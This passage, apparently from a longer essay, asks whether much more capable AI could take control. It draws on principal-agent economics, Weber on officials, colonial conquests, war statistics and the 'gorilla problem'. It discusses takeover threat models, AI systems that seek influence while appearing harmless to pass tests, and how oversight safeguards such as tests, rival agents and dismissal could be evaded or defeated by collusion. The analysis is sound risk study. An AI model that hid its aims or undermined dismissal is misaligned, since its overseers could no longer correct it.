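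The figure of 20 standard deviations doesn't mean much either. An IQ score describes a person's rank among other people, so someone with an IQ of 130 is in the top 2.3%. A score that no human could reach has no rank, so we can't say whether a machine is 10 or 20 standard deviations ahead.

The people in these studies also share limits on what a more able person can do with that advantage. They each have one body, need sleep and retire at around the same age. A brilliant official can work in only one office at a time, whereas an AI system with enough copies could work in 10,000. People also share basic legal rights, which help an able person to gain power. The conscript with the highest score could stand for parliament, own shares or start a company, but in most countries an AI system can't do any of these in its own name.

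Machines may also acquire the other traits behind human power. The Swedish psychologists rated noncognitive ability by talking to each conscript and judging how he came across. An AI system could learn to come across as persistent, calm and responsible, and might do so with millions of people at once. Its advantage would then extend beyond the ability that the written test measured.

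## When the less informed party supervises the better informed

People often give orders to others who know far more than they do. A minister directs officials who have spent decades on the tax code, and a patient decides whether a surgeon may operate. These gaps are mostly in knowledge of a single field, so they are much smaller than the gap Hinton expects between machines and people. But researchers can measure how much the less informed side loses in such cases and study what limits the loss.

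### The dilettante and the expert

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (published posthumously, 1921–22) that experts usually have the advantage over the less informed people who supervise them. Sager and Rosser (2021) stress in *Weberian Bureaucracy* that his account of officials is an *ideal type*, a simplified model that real administrations match only in part.

Weber compared the political master to a dilettante facing an expert, and thought the comparison held whether the master was a parliament, an elected president or a king. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Officials also protect their advantage by keeping secrets, as the Persian shah's treasury officials did by using a secret script.

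Weber concluded from officials' secrecy that an absolute monarch has less power over them than a constitutional king does. The absolute monarch learns about the administration only from the people who run it, while the constitutional king also hears from their critics. A king doesn't need to know as much as his officials to supervise them, but a second source of information helps a great deal.

Weber didn't conclude that officials rule. A monarch could easily replace an awkward official because others were always waiting for promotion, and only officials with money of their own could afford to defy him for long. An occupying army could take over a whole administration by replacing the people at the top. Weber also denied that being indispensable is enough to give a group power, since slaves were at least as indispensable as officials wherever they did most of the work. Slaves could rarely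 refuse to work as a group, so they gained little leverage from being needed.

His evidence consists of examples, mostly from Prussia and Russia, and he had no count of how often masters got their way. Some plainly did. Frederick William I of Prussia hardly ever met his ministers as a group but had considerable influence because he made them write to him and wrote his decisions in the margins of their letters.

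### What an agent can keep

Economists study the same problem with the *principal-agent model*, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent whose aims differ from the principal's. The agent may have *hidden information*, such as an estate agent's knowledge of what a house would fetch. The agent may also take a *hidden action*, as when a mechanic replaces a part that still worked. Because the principal can't see these things, the agent can gain more than the pay needed to make the job worth doing, and the extra gain is called an *agency rent*. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) recommends the same model for AI agents that delegate work to one another.

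Suppose the tax office hires a consultant to repair a program that will save it $100,000 if it works. A careful repair costs her $10,000 worth of effort and works 80% of the time. A hasty one costs her nothing and works 40% of the time. The office can see whether the program works but not how careful she was, and it can't fine her if the repair fails. It therefore offers a bonus b for success. She will take care only if

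0.8b − 10,000 ≥ 0.4b,

so the bonus has to be at least $25,000. She then earns $20,000 on average for $10,000 worth of effort, which gives her an agency rent of $10,000. The office is left with $60,000 on average. It would have had $70,000 if it could have watched her work, and $40,000 if it had offered no bonus and accepted a hasty repair.

Now suppose the office can't tell whether the program works and has to rely on a test. The consultant understands the test so well that she can make a hasty repair pass it 60% of the time, although the repair still works only 40% of the time. The bonus needed to make her take care rises to $50,000 and her rent to $30,000. The office is left with $40,000, no more than it would get from a hasty repair with no bonus.

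Her greater knowledge costs the office money. But the office never does worse than $40,000, however well she understands the test, because the worst she can do in this example is rush.

### How much experts take in practice

Estate agents sometimes sell their own houses, which shows how they act when they bear the cost themselves. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more than other houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. According to NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, the study covered 98,000 sales in the suburbs of Chicago, including about 3,300 of agents' own homes, and controlled for the houses' location, characteristics and condition.

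The usual commission explains why an agent might hurry a client. It is 6%, but the seller's agent keeps only about 1.5% of the price after sharing the commission with the buyer's agent and paying her firm. On a $300,000 house, an extra 3.7% is worth $11,100 to the owner and $167 to the agent, who would have to keep showing the house to get it. So a better informed agent can lose a client a lot of money while gaining little herself. The 3.7% may be somewhat too high, because agents' own houses may be better in ways that the records don't show.

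*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) used birth records from California and Texas to study patients who know as much as the person treating them. In California, mothers who were doctors were identified by matching names with a list of practising physicians. Mothers who were doctors were about 10% less likely than comparable patients to have a caesarean section. If the rate were 30 in 100 for other patients, it would be about 27 in 100 for doctors. Only a quarter of the difference arose because doctors went to different hospitals or obstetricians.

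Johnson and Rehavi compared hospitals with different financial incentives, including some owned by insurers that collect a fixed premium and so have less to gain from an extra operation. The incentives had a large effect on how often patients had a caesarean, but hardly any effect when the patient was a doctor. Doctors might be healthier than other patients or have stronger views about surgery, but differences in health wouldn't easily explain this pattern. Doctors also had better health outcomes, which suggests that some of the extra operations did harm.

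How much an expert can take from a client depends on the client's incentive to question the bill as well as the gap in knowledge between them. Suppose two car owners know equally little about engines, but only one has insurance that pays for repairs. A dishonest mechanic can probably overcharge the insured owner by more, because she has less reason to question the bill.

In both studies, the clients lost only on the job in question and kept control of everything else. But the researchers could measure the losses only because some sellers and patients were experts themselves and could be compared with the rest. If no person knew as much as the agent, nobody could make that comparison, and the agent could take much more without anyone finding out.

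### Safeguards that don't need equal knowledge

**Payment by results** lets a principal judge the outcome without understanding the work, but it requires a result that the principal can measure and the agent can't fake. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that contracts between people usually leave some cases out. A contract for a crop of peas may not mention what happens if the peas are rotten. A judge or the farmer's sense of fairness will usually fill the gap, but a far more capable agent with no such sense could find many more gaps to use. In the consultant's case, raising her chance of passing the test with hasty work from 40% to 60% was enough to make the bonus pointless. If the agent who runs the test were cooperating with her, the test would be worthless.

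**Rival agents** can keep one another honest and lower what they charge. Weber described rulers who put their experts on councils so that each would expose the others' mistakes. Rivals can also compete away the rent. If many equally good consultants wanted the job, each would be willing to pay up to $10,000 to get it, as long as they had the money in advance. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, note that competition may be stronger among AI systems because they are easy to copy. Rivalry helps only if several able agents actually compete. A system far ahead of all others would have no rivals, and copies of one system might agree on a price or miss the same mistakes.

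**A second opinion** is useful when the client can't judge the first one. Suppose 30% of dentists would recommend treatment to a patient who doesn't need any. If two dentists decide independently, the chance that both do so is

0.3² = 9%.

If the two advisers are friends who back each other up, the figure stays at 30%. The second adviser also has to understand the problem about as well as the first. A human doctor may not be able to check the diagnosis of a far more capable machine, and a second machine helps only if it isn't working with the first or making the same mistakes.

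**Liability** makes bad work expensive if a court can discover it and the agent has something to lose. A hasty repair saves the consultant $10,000. If the office has a one in four chance of proving that she rushed, a fine of just over $40,000 would deter her. If her lead in knowledge cuts that chance to one in 100, the fine has to exceed $1 million, which is more than most consultants own. Courts also rely on other experts to explain what went wrong, and those experts may refuse to testify against a colleague. An AI system normally owns nothing, so its developer or owner would have to pay the fine, and they may not know what it did either.

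**The right to dismiss** is the safeguard that requires the least knowledge, because a principal can use it on suspicion alone. In a passage reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber observes that laymen can judge an expert's qualifications only by experience, after he has served. Dismissal therefore works best where mistakes show up soon and are small enough for the principal to survive. The principal also needs a replacement, as Emerson's theory of dependence would predict, and the agent must be unable to prevent the dismissal. People have this right over present AI systems, but a much more capable system might hide its mistakes for longer or make itself too hard to replace.

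Agents who cooperate can defeat supervision without being any cleverer than the person they serve. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. An emperor could dismiss one guardsman but not the whole Guard, because he had nobody else to enforce the order. Septimius Severus was able to dismiss them all a few months later because he had brought his own legions.

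### The dispute over what this means for AI

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) says he thinks people could lose control to AI systems that they had, in effect, hired as useful agents. In the first part of his two-part account, people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and the measures gradually diverge from what people want. A police force that aims to reduce reported crime, for example, can end up suppressing complaints. People correct such problems for a while, until the whole system becomes too complicated for them to understand.

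In the second part, training happens to produce some systems that want influence. Such a system gains influence by doing its job well and seeming harmless, so it would pass the same tests as a harmless one. Christiano thinks anyone trying to root out these systems must have "some kind of epistemic advantage" over them, meaning that they know or understand something the systems don't. If that's right, the safeguards above would help for a while but eventually fail, and an automated army, for example, might then ignore a general's orders.

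Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this doesn't fit what economists have found about agents. He thought it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If people lose 10% to their agents on work worth $100, they keep $90. If AI doubles the value to $200 and they still lose 10%, they keep $180, so they are better off with the more capable agent. For people to end up worse off, losses would have to grow much faster than the benefits, and Hanson knew of no research to support that.

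Hanson lists many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, unreliable information about results, agents with no close substitute, and agents who can easily coordinate. Greater intelligence isn't among them. Economists usually treat agents as perfectly rational, which he takes to mean infinitely smart, and still find modest rents. He therefore thinks people who expect AI to be radically different should have to show why.

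The point about perfect rationality is weaker than it sounds, because economists usually treat the principal as perfectly rational too. In such a model, the consultant knows things that the office doesn't, but the office is equally intelligent. It understands exactly what she might do and designs the best possible contract in response. Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, asked several specialists, and found only two papers. One reader complained that they hadn't described how they searched, so they may have missed some, but the specialists they quote agree that such models are rare.

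Hanson also asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to help run the kingdom. He suspects that the child would do better with abler agents to choose from. England had a twelve-year-old king in 1483, Edward V, whose uncle and protector Richard took the throne within three months. But when Henry VI inherited the crown as a baby in 1422, the lords refused to let one of his uncles rule alone and governed through a council, and Henry grew up to take charge himself. Two cases can't settle much, but whether rivals watched one another seems to have mattered more than how clever the uncles were. Those rivals were people, though, and it's much less clear that rival AI systems would protect a human principal rather than divide the kingdom among themselves.

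Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his story doesn't need unusually large rents. People could become richer in absolute terms while AI systems collectively gained a growing share of influence. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off unless it ends in conflict. The worst losses would come later, if AI systems used that influence in a war or a struggle over scarce resources. Economists' models of agents cover the size of the rents but not what agents do with them afterwards.

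This answers Hanson's main objection, but the size of the rents matters for another reason. If AI systems kept a tenth of everything they produced, and came to produce nearly everything, they would have almost a tenth of all income. That alone wouldn't put them in charge, but their share of wealth could keep growing if they saved most of their income while people spent theirs. Hanson and Christiano agree that without rents, the wealth would go to the systems' owners. Carlier and Davidson suggest that even if an AI system never receives a wage, it could take its rent as extra computing power to use for its own purposes. They expect rents to rise if the work becomes more complex and harder to monitor, and to fall if AI systems compete.

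They also consider Bostrom and Yudkowsky's version of the danger, in which a system does something catastrophic that nobody had thought of. In most models, the principal knows every action the agent could take. The consultant's office loses at most $30,000 compared with perfect monitoring because she can only be careful or hasty. If she could also use her access to steal $1 million, and the office had never considered this, the $30,000 limit would no longer hold. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that such a model is easy to write down, and that economists give it little attention because the conclusion is so immediate. The lack of catastrophes in the published models therefore isn't evidence that they can't happen.

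Hanson was not persuaded. He replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had every reason to include this unawareness in their models if models without it were failing to explain real cases. This is a fair reply about ordinary agents, but it is weaker for a wide intelligence gap, because economists have had no such cases to explain.

Most models also assume that courts will enforce any contract. Carlier and Davidson accept that this fails if AI systems become too powerful for human institutions to punish. But they argue that people would promptly notice and stop using AI, so wherever people do use it, contracts should be enforceable. A reader objected that people might not notice in time if systems behaved well until they no longer had to, or might notice and carry on because the losses were small compared with the benefits. A car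 owner whose insurer pays for repairs has a milder version of the second problem, since she has little reason to dispute the bill.

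## Unequal technology between societies

Differences in power between societies have often been far wider than those between individuals. When Spaniards reached Mexico and Peru, or British gunboats entered Chinese rivers, one side had weapons, ships and ways of organising people that the other lacked. In the Americas the newcomers also carried diseases to which local people had no immunity. These encounters are evidence about when a party with better tools and methods manages to control a much larger one. They are relevant to AI because a very capable system would presumably have to turn its ability into tools and methods before it could defeat anyone. Nobody has shown that the people on one side were more intelligent than those on the other, so whether a more intelligent party takes control can't be inferred from these cases.

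The comparison may understate the disadvantage people would have against a far more intelligent AI. An Ethiopian soldier could learn to use a rifle as well as an Italian could, and a Japanese engineer could learn to build one. People might not be able to copy what such an AI did, or even understand it.

### Three small forces

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest. Fighting broke out, and he lost many of his men escaping the city. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state hostile to the Aztecs. In May 1521 he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. They faced 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs and took the city. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor, Atahualpa, at their first meeting. Between 1510 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque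 seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal, which gave it control of a large part of the Indian Ocean's trade.

The figures for Mexico and Peru come from *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Its author, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that a small force can take over a large society without an overwhelming advantage. He is replying to the view that this requires more power than everyone else combined. The conquistadors were vastly outnumbered, and Spain and Portugal never committed anything close to their full strength. Guns, steel and horses helped the conquistadors, but local warriors could still kill an armoured man, and gunpowder was scarce. The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean fought opponents who also had cannon.

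Kokotajlo thinks the rest of the conquerors' advantage came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for about a century, and Pizarro could imitate Cortés. The conquerors knew when they could get away with breaking their word, whereas Atahualpa had never dealt with such people. Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving his weapons to 500 local warriors, training them and going home. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did.

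The example removes the Spaniards' other advantages along with their cunning, though. Five hundred Tlaxcalans with Spanish guns would have had no ships bringing more men and powder, and other cities would have seen them as an old enemy rather than a useful new ally. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports the historian Matthew Restall's view that the Aztecs were themselves accomplished diplomats who knew all about hard political bargaining.

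Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system could take over with fairly modest advantages if it had human partners. People with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and the advisers might end up giving the orders. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books hadn't changed his overall opinion.

### Allies, epidemics and civil war

Restall thinks earlier writers gave the Spaniards too much credit for the conquest. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his 2003 book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the Spaniards' native allies vastly outnumbered them, so the conquest was in many respects a civil war. He accepts that steel weapons mattered, along with disease and political rivalries. But in a passage that SuperSummary quotes, he calls the idea that weapons explain everything "a modern manifestation of the old superiority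 myth". In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a Times Higher Education reviewer complains that Restall sometimes attacks positions that few readers hold today.

Some scholars do put technology first, but they define it broadly. An essay on the website Hall of Ma'at sets out the case that Spanish technology was enough to ensure victory if it includes printing presses, ships and navigation tools as well as guns and steel. By this definition, technology partly caused even the epidemics, because the ships brought them.

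Readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease explained most of the conquerors' success. He replied that disease can't have cut the strength of these societies by more than about 90%. A force that appeared to have beaten a society 10,000 times its size would then have beaten one 1,000 times its size, which is still remarkable. But a society's strength may fall much further than its population, because losing a ruler shortly before or during an invasion can do more damage than losing a tenth of the army. An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons Atahualpa and Huáscar fought a civil war over the succession. Smallpox also killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac between Cortés's flight from the capital and his return.

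Kokotajlo's other reply is that disease didn't help the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. That is true, but they took ports and left the large inland states alone. So in none of his three cases did a small force take a large state without an epidemic.

Bengal, in what is now India and Bangladesh, is a better case for him. In 1757 Robert Clive of the British East India Company met the ruler's army of about 50,000 at Plassey with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian. He had already made a deal with one of the opposing commanders, Mir Jafar, who held his troops back and became ruler afterwards. Eight years later the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It had taken control of a country of more than 20 million people with weapons only somewhat better than its opponents', and no epidemic had helped it at Plassey.

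Allies can make a small group powerful even if it isn't especially able. Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament of 100. Any two have a majority, so the party with two seats is as useful a partner as either of the others. If one party held 60 seats, nobody would need the smallest party. Similarly, Cortés would have mattered much less if all the peoples of central Mexico had been on the same side. He didn't create their divisions. Tlaxcala had already been fighting the Aztecs for decades, and it used the Spaniards for its own purposes.

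Still, the allies don't fully explain the outcome, since Spain, rather than its ally Tlaxcala, ended up ruling Mexico. Tlaxcala kept only its local government and some privileges. More Spaniards kept arriving with horses and weapons, while no Mexican fleet could reach Spain, and epidemics kept killing local people. The Spaniards' advantages made them worth joining and then kept them in charge, although these advantages would probably not have been enough against a united opponent.

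### Expeditions that failed

Famous conquests are a biased sample because they leave out the attempts that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition survived the overland journey to Mexico. The Portuguese attacked Aden in 1513 and failed to take it, and a Chinese fleet drove them from the Chinese coast in 1521. In southern Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback, destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío river after 1598, and stayed independent until the nineteenth century.

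Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. That is a fair reply about empires, but large empires may have been easier to take than many smaller societies, because they already had a capital, a tax system and a population used to obeying orders from above. The Mapuche, by contrast, had no single ruler to capture.

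Nobody has a complete list of attempts, so the success rate of small forces is unknown. Three successes in four attempts would suggest that small forces usually win, while three in 40 would suggest that the winners were lucky. Some successes may also be missing from the record, because a people that newcomers destroyed quickly may have left hardly any trace.

### Steamships, quinine and firearms

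The historian Daniel Headrick studied why European technology brought control in some places and periods but not others. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), he attributes European expansion into Africa and Asia in the nineteenth century largely to a few inventions, each of which removed a particular obstacle.

In China, the obstacle for Europeans was getting inland, because their sailing ships could dominate a coast but had trouble going up a river against wind and current. In the First Opium War, between Britain and China, the British steamer *Nemesis* could travel up shallow rivers and tow larger warships. In 1842 a British fleet reached the point where the Grand Canal, which carried grain to the capital, crossed the Yangtze, and China agreed to terms soon afterwards.

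Malaria was the main obstacle in West Africa. An 1832 expedition up the Niger lost 39 of its 48 Europeans. In 1854 the members of another expedition up the river took quinine every day, and none of the Europeans died. Better guns then made a large difference. When European soldiers still used muzzle-loading muskets, many of their opponents had guns about as good. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns and fast-firing rifles killed about 11,000 people and lost fewer than 50 of their own.

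The same advantages were of little use in Afghanistan. In January 1842, a few months before its success on the Yangtze, Britain lost an entire army there. About 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers left Kabul, and nearly all of them died or were taken captive. Steamers couldn't reach Kabul, and the Afghans' long-barrelled guns could shoot farther than British muskets.

Russia had a similar problem in the Caucasus. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) describes how Chechen fighters attacked Russian columns from the beech forests and disappeared before the Russians could respond. Russia had heavy artillery that could destroy the fighters' mountain strongholds, but couldn't get it there. Russia eventually cut down much of the forest and won in 1859, after nearly 30 years. A lead in technology is therefore always a lead in doing certain things in certain surroundings. Whether it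 will bring control depends on whether the technology removes what is stopping the stronger party.

### Buying and copying the technology

Opponents could also obtain the new weapons. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia spent years buying rifles from European countries, including Italy, which hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. Italy then tried to take control by force. At Adwa in 1896, roughly 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with modern rifles, met an Italian-led force of about 17,000 and killed or captured around half of it. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year.

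Menelik could do this because several European powers were competing for influence and for sales. Buying weapons protected Ethiopia for about 40 years, but it did not build an industry that could make them, so it fell behind again as weapons improved. In 1935, while other countries restricted arms sales to Ethiopia, Italy invaded again with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and took the capital in seven months.

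Japan learned to make Western technology itself. American warships forced the country to open its ports in 1854, and treaties then limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. After a change of government in 1868, Japan sent many of its leaders abroad to study, hired thousands of foreign experts, and built its own schools, arsenals and shipyards. It defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. It was still buying what it couldn't build, including the battleships at the centre of its fleet in 1905, which came from British yards.

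China had bought modern warships too, including two German battleships that were larger than anything Japan had in 1894. It still lost, so having the equipment was not enough. Japan had spent decades changing its government and army as well as its weapons. It had that time partly because the Western powers mostly wanted to trade with Japan and didn't try to conquer it.

### How often the stronger side wins

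Arreguín-Toft compiled a list of wars since 1800 between sides of very unequal strength. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the figure for the stronger side, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the war if the ratio was still at least 5 to 1. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio was

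(194 million × 2.5 million / 2) / (19 million × 256,000) ≈ 50.

In a later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, he reports that the stronger side won 71.5% of 200 such wars. Its success rate fell in each half-century. The last column of the table comes from the earlier article, whose list of wars is slightly different:

| Period | Stronger side won | Wars in which the sides used opposite approaches |
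|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the decline to strategy. A direct approach aims to destroy the other side's ability to fight, as in a conventional battle. An indirect approach aims to break its will, through guerrilla warfare by the weaker side or attacks on civilians by the stronger. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides took the same approach, but only 37% when they took opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches last longer, and the stronger side's public or leaders lose patience.

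The change in strategies is too small to account for most of the decline. The share of wars with opposite approaches rose by 16.3 percentage points, and each such war lowers the stronger side's chance of winning by 39 points. Together they would reduce its success rate by

0.163 × 39 ≈ 6 points,

but the rate actually fell by more than 39. Countries also choose their strategies with an eye to their chances, so some of the difference between 76% and 37% may have other causes.

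Arreguín-Toft's coding raises further doubts. He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, which makes the weak look more successful than they were. He describes Vietnam in the text as a war of opposite approaches, but his list of cases codes it as one in which the approaches matched. His measure of strength also leaves out technology. He lists the Second Opium War of 1856 to 1860 as a loss for the stronger side, but Britain and France won it, so the "strong" side must be China. Wars like this are evidence that better technology can beat greater size, but he counts them as victories for the weak.

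Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, criticise the list for combining several kinds of conflict. They collected 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, including only wars in which the rebels relied on guerrilla warfare. Great powers defeated the rebels in 81% of their wars before the First World War and 40% after it, compared with 80% and 33% for other states. Great powers therefore did hardly any better than other states in the early period and only modestly better later.

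Lyall and Wilson blame the change on mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies had to get food and fodder from the people around them, and so learned who those people were. An army with trucks and tanks brings its supplies from far away and learns much less about the population. In their data, more mechanised armies were more likely to lose to guerrillas. If they are right, a technology that wins battles can make a country harder to control. But much else changed after the First World War, and MacDonald's *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013) attributes the decline to the political context of these wars rather than to a change in how the sides fought.

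All these figures leave out weak societies that gave in without a fight. A government that expects to lose badly will often accept an unfavorable treaty, as Japan did in the 1850s, so no war appears in the list. The stronger side therefore probably gets its way more often than its record in wars suggests.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It gained limited political control from this lead, even though the lead looks like the kind Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments across eastern Europe, and the Soviet government rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. In 1948 the Soviet Union cut off road and rail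 access to West Berlin, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

The American nuclear lead was smaller than it looked. The United States had about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and none was ready for immediate use. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. The lead was also shorter than the Americans expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next month, partly because spies had passed on the American design.

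The United States could have tried to use its nuclear monopoly more aggressively. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. But American leaders didn't want another war, and a bomb that can destroy a city is of little use in governing it. The case shows that a large lead doesn't automatically bring control, but we can't tell from it what would have happened if a government with more bombs and fewer scruples had held the monopoly.

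It is unclear from later nuclear crises whether the side with more bombs tends to get its way. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that it does. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, corrected errors in his data and found that the result depends heavily on how one codes the crises. Both studies deal with countries that each had nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about what happens when only one side has them.

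### When a lead turns into control

A lead is only useful while it lasts. If the stronger side needs T years to gain control and its opponent needs L years to obtain something comparable, the stronger side has to win while

T < L.

Cortés conquered the Aztecs in two years, too quickly for them to acquire horses or steel. Italy waited about seven years after claiming a protectorate over Ethiopia, long enough for Menelik to arm his soldiers. In the Indian Ocean, Oman captured Portuguese ships, built its own fleet, and took Mombasa from Portugal in 1698. For AI, L depends on how soon other people can get systems of similar ability. Stolen software could make L very short, as stolen designs did for the atomic bomb.

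Local help makes a territory easier to control as well as to conquer. France held Indochina for about 60 years with a locally based army of some 15,000. After 1946 it had far better weapons and more soldiers, but it was fighting an organised nationalist movement and lost within eight years. Relying on local people is also risky for the stronger side. The Indian rebellion of 1857 began among the East India Company's Indian soldiers, and Britain put it down with the help of Indian troops who stayed loyal. An AI system that needed people to run its power stations and carry out its orders would face a similar risk until it could replace them.

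Control also depends on how much force the stronger side is willing to use. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because their survival isn't at stake, so they give up first. Weaker parties sometimes count on restraint. In March 1900, after Britain took the first Boer capital in South Africa, the Boer commanders were almost evenly divided over whether to surrender. Arreguín-Toft writes that their faith in British civility was the deciding factor in choosing guerrilla war. Britain won after putting Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. France also used torture to defeat the rebels in the city of Algiers in 1957, but news of the torture strengthened opposition at home, and France gave up Algeria within five years. Brutality hurts the stronger side politically only if someone whose support it needs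 objects. An AI system that cared little about people and no longer needed them might not be restrained by their objections.

The weaker side can also learn to counter a technology without obtaining it. North Vietnam's commanders studied their early battles with American troops and saw that their own units nearly always lost to the American combination of movement and firepower. They began getting so close, so quickly, that the Americans couldn't use artillery or aircraft without hitting their own soldiers, and they shifted more of their effort to guerrilla war. They could make these changes because they understood why they were losing. In every case here, the people on both sides were about equally able to work that out, so these cases don't show what happens when one side is less able.

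## What the human position among species shows

Gorillas are a closer parallel than North Vietnam to a party facing something much more intelligent. North Vietnam's commanders could study how the Americans fought and change their own methods, but gorillas can't do that with people. Gorillas' ancestors split from the common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees 8.5 to 12 million years ago, according to the US National Institutes of Health. The Sanger Institute's *What have we got in common with a Gorilla?* (2012) described surviving gorillas as a few isolated and endangered populations in central Africa. Their fate now depends mostly on people. In the Virunga mountains, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 in 2016, largely because tourists paid to see them and people guarded them from poachers.

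The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the *gorilla problem*. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) asked how people could keep power forever over entities that will eventually become more powerful than people. If intelligence is what put people in charge of gorillas, the comparison suggests that people couldn't. Campanella (2024) also describes the problem in terms of intelligence, and attributes human dominance to our much bigger brains.

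Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Grace points out that elephants don't rule gnats. Elephants now depend on human protection, though their brains are about three times the size of ours. Most gaps in intelligence between species have given the more intelligent one no control over the other, so the human case is an exception that needs explaining. Perhaps control requires more intelligence than any other animal has, or perhaps it comes from something else about people.

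### What one person can do alone

Carlsmith notes that a single human with no education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), partly with stories of explorers stranded in places where other people lived comfortably.

In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two British ships into the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island, and all 129 men died. Inuit had lived in the area for centuries, hunting seals through the ice and making snow houses and fur clothing. Starting in 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and then sailed on.

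Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate the spore cases of a fern called nardoo, and the explorers copied them but probably skipped steps that make nardoo safe to eat. They ate plenty of it and still wasted away. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

These cases have other possible explanations. More than 100 sailors arrived at once, and hunting around King William Island may not have been able to feed that many people, however much they knew. Henrich also chose the stories because the explorers failed. But it is hard to argue that the explorers died because they were less intelligent than the Inuit and the Yandruwandha. The local people had inherited methods that no newcomer could invent in a season.

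In *cumulative culture*, people pass on what they have learned accurately enough for it to build up over many generations. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) describes this as the mechanism behind the compounding growth of human technology. Children can come up with apes' ways of using tools by themselves, as *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* reports, but nobody invents a steamship without building on what others have learned.

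Henrich also argued that a group can lose skills if it has too few people to learn from. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 12,000 years ago. Several thousand years later, Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and largely stopped eating fish. In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better. The change in average skill per generation is

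−α + β × (0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of learners, α (alpha) is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. A larger population has a better chance of producing a copy that beats the original. If α is eight times β, the skill improves in a population of more than about 1,700 learners and declines in a smaller one.

Critics reply that Tasmanians may have had good reasons to change, for instance if seals and other game were more worth catching than fish. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the evidence doesn't support a general link between population size and the complexity of a culture. The Tasmanian case is therefore much weaker evidence than the cases of stranded explorers, whose difficulties eyewitnesses recorded at the time.

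### Children and apes on the same tests

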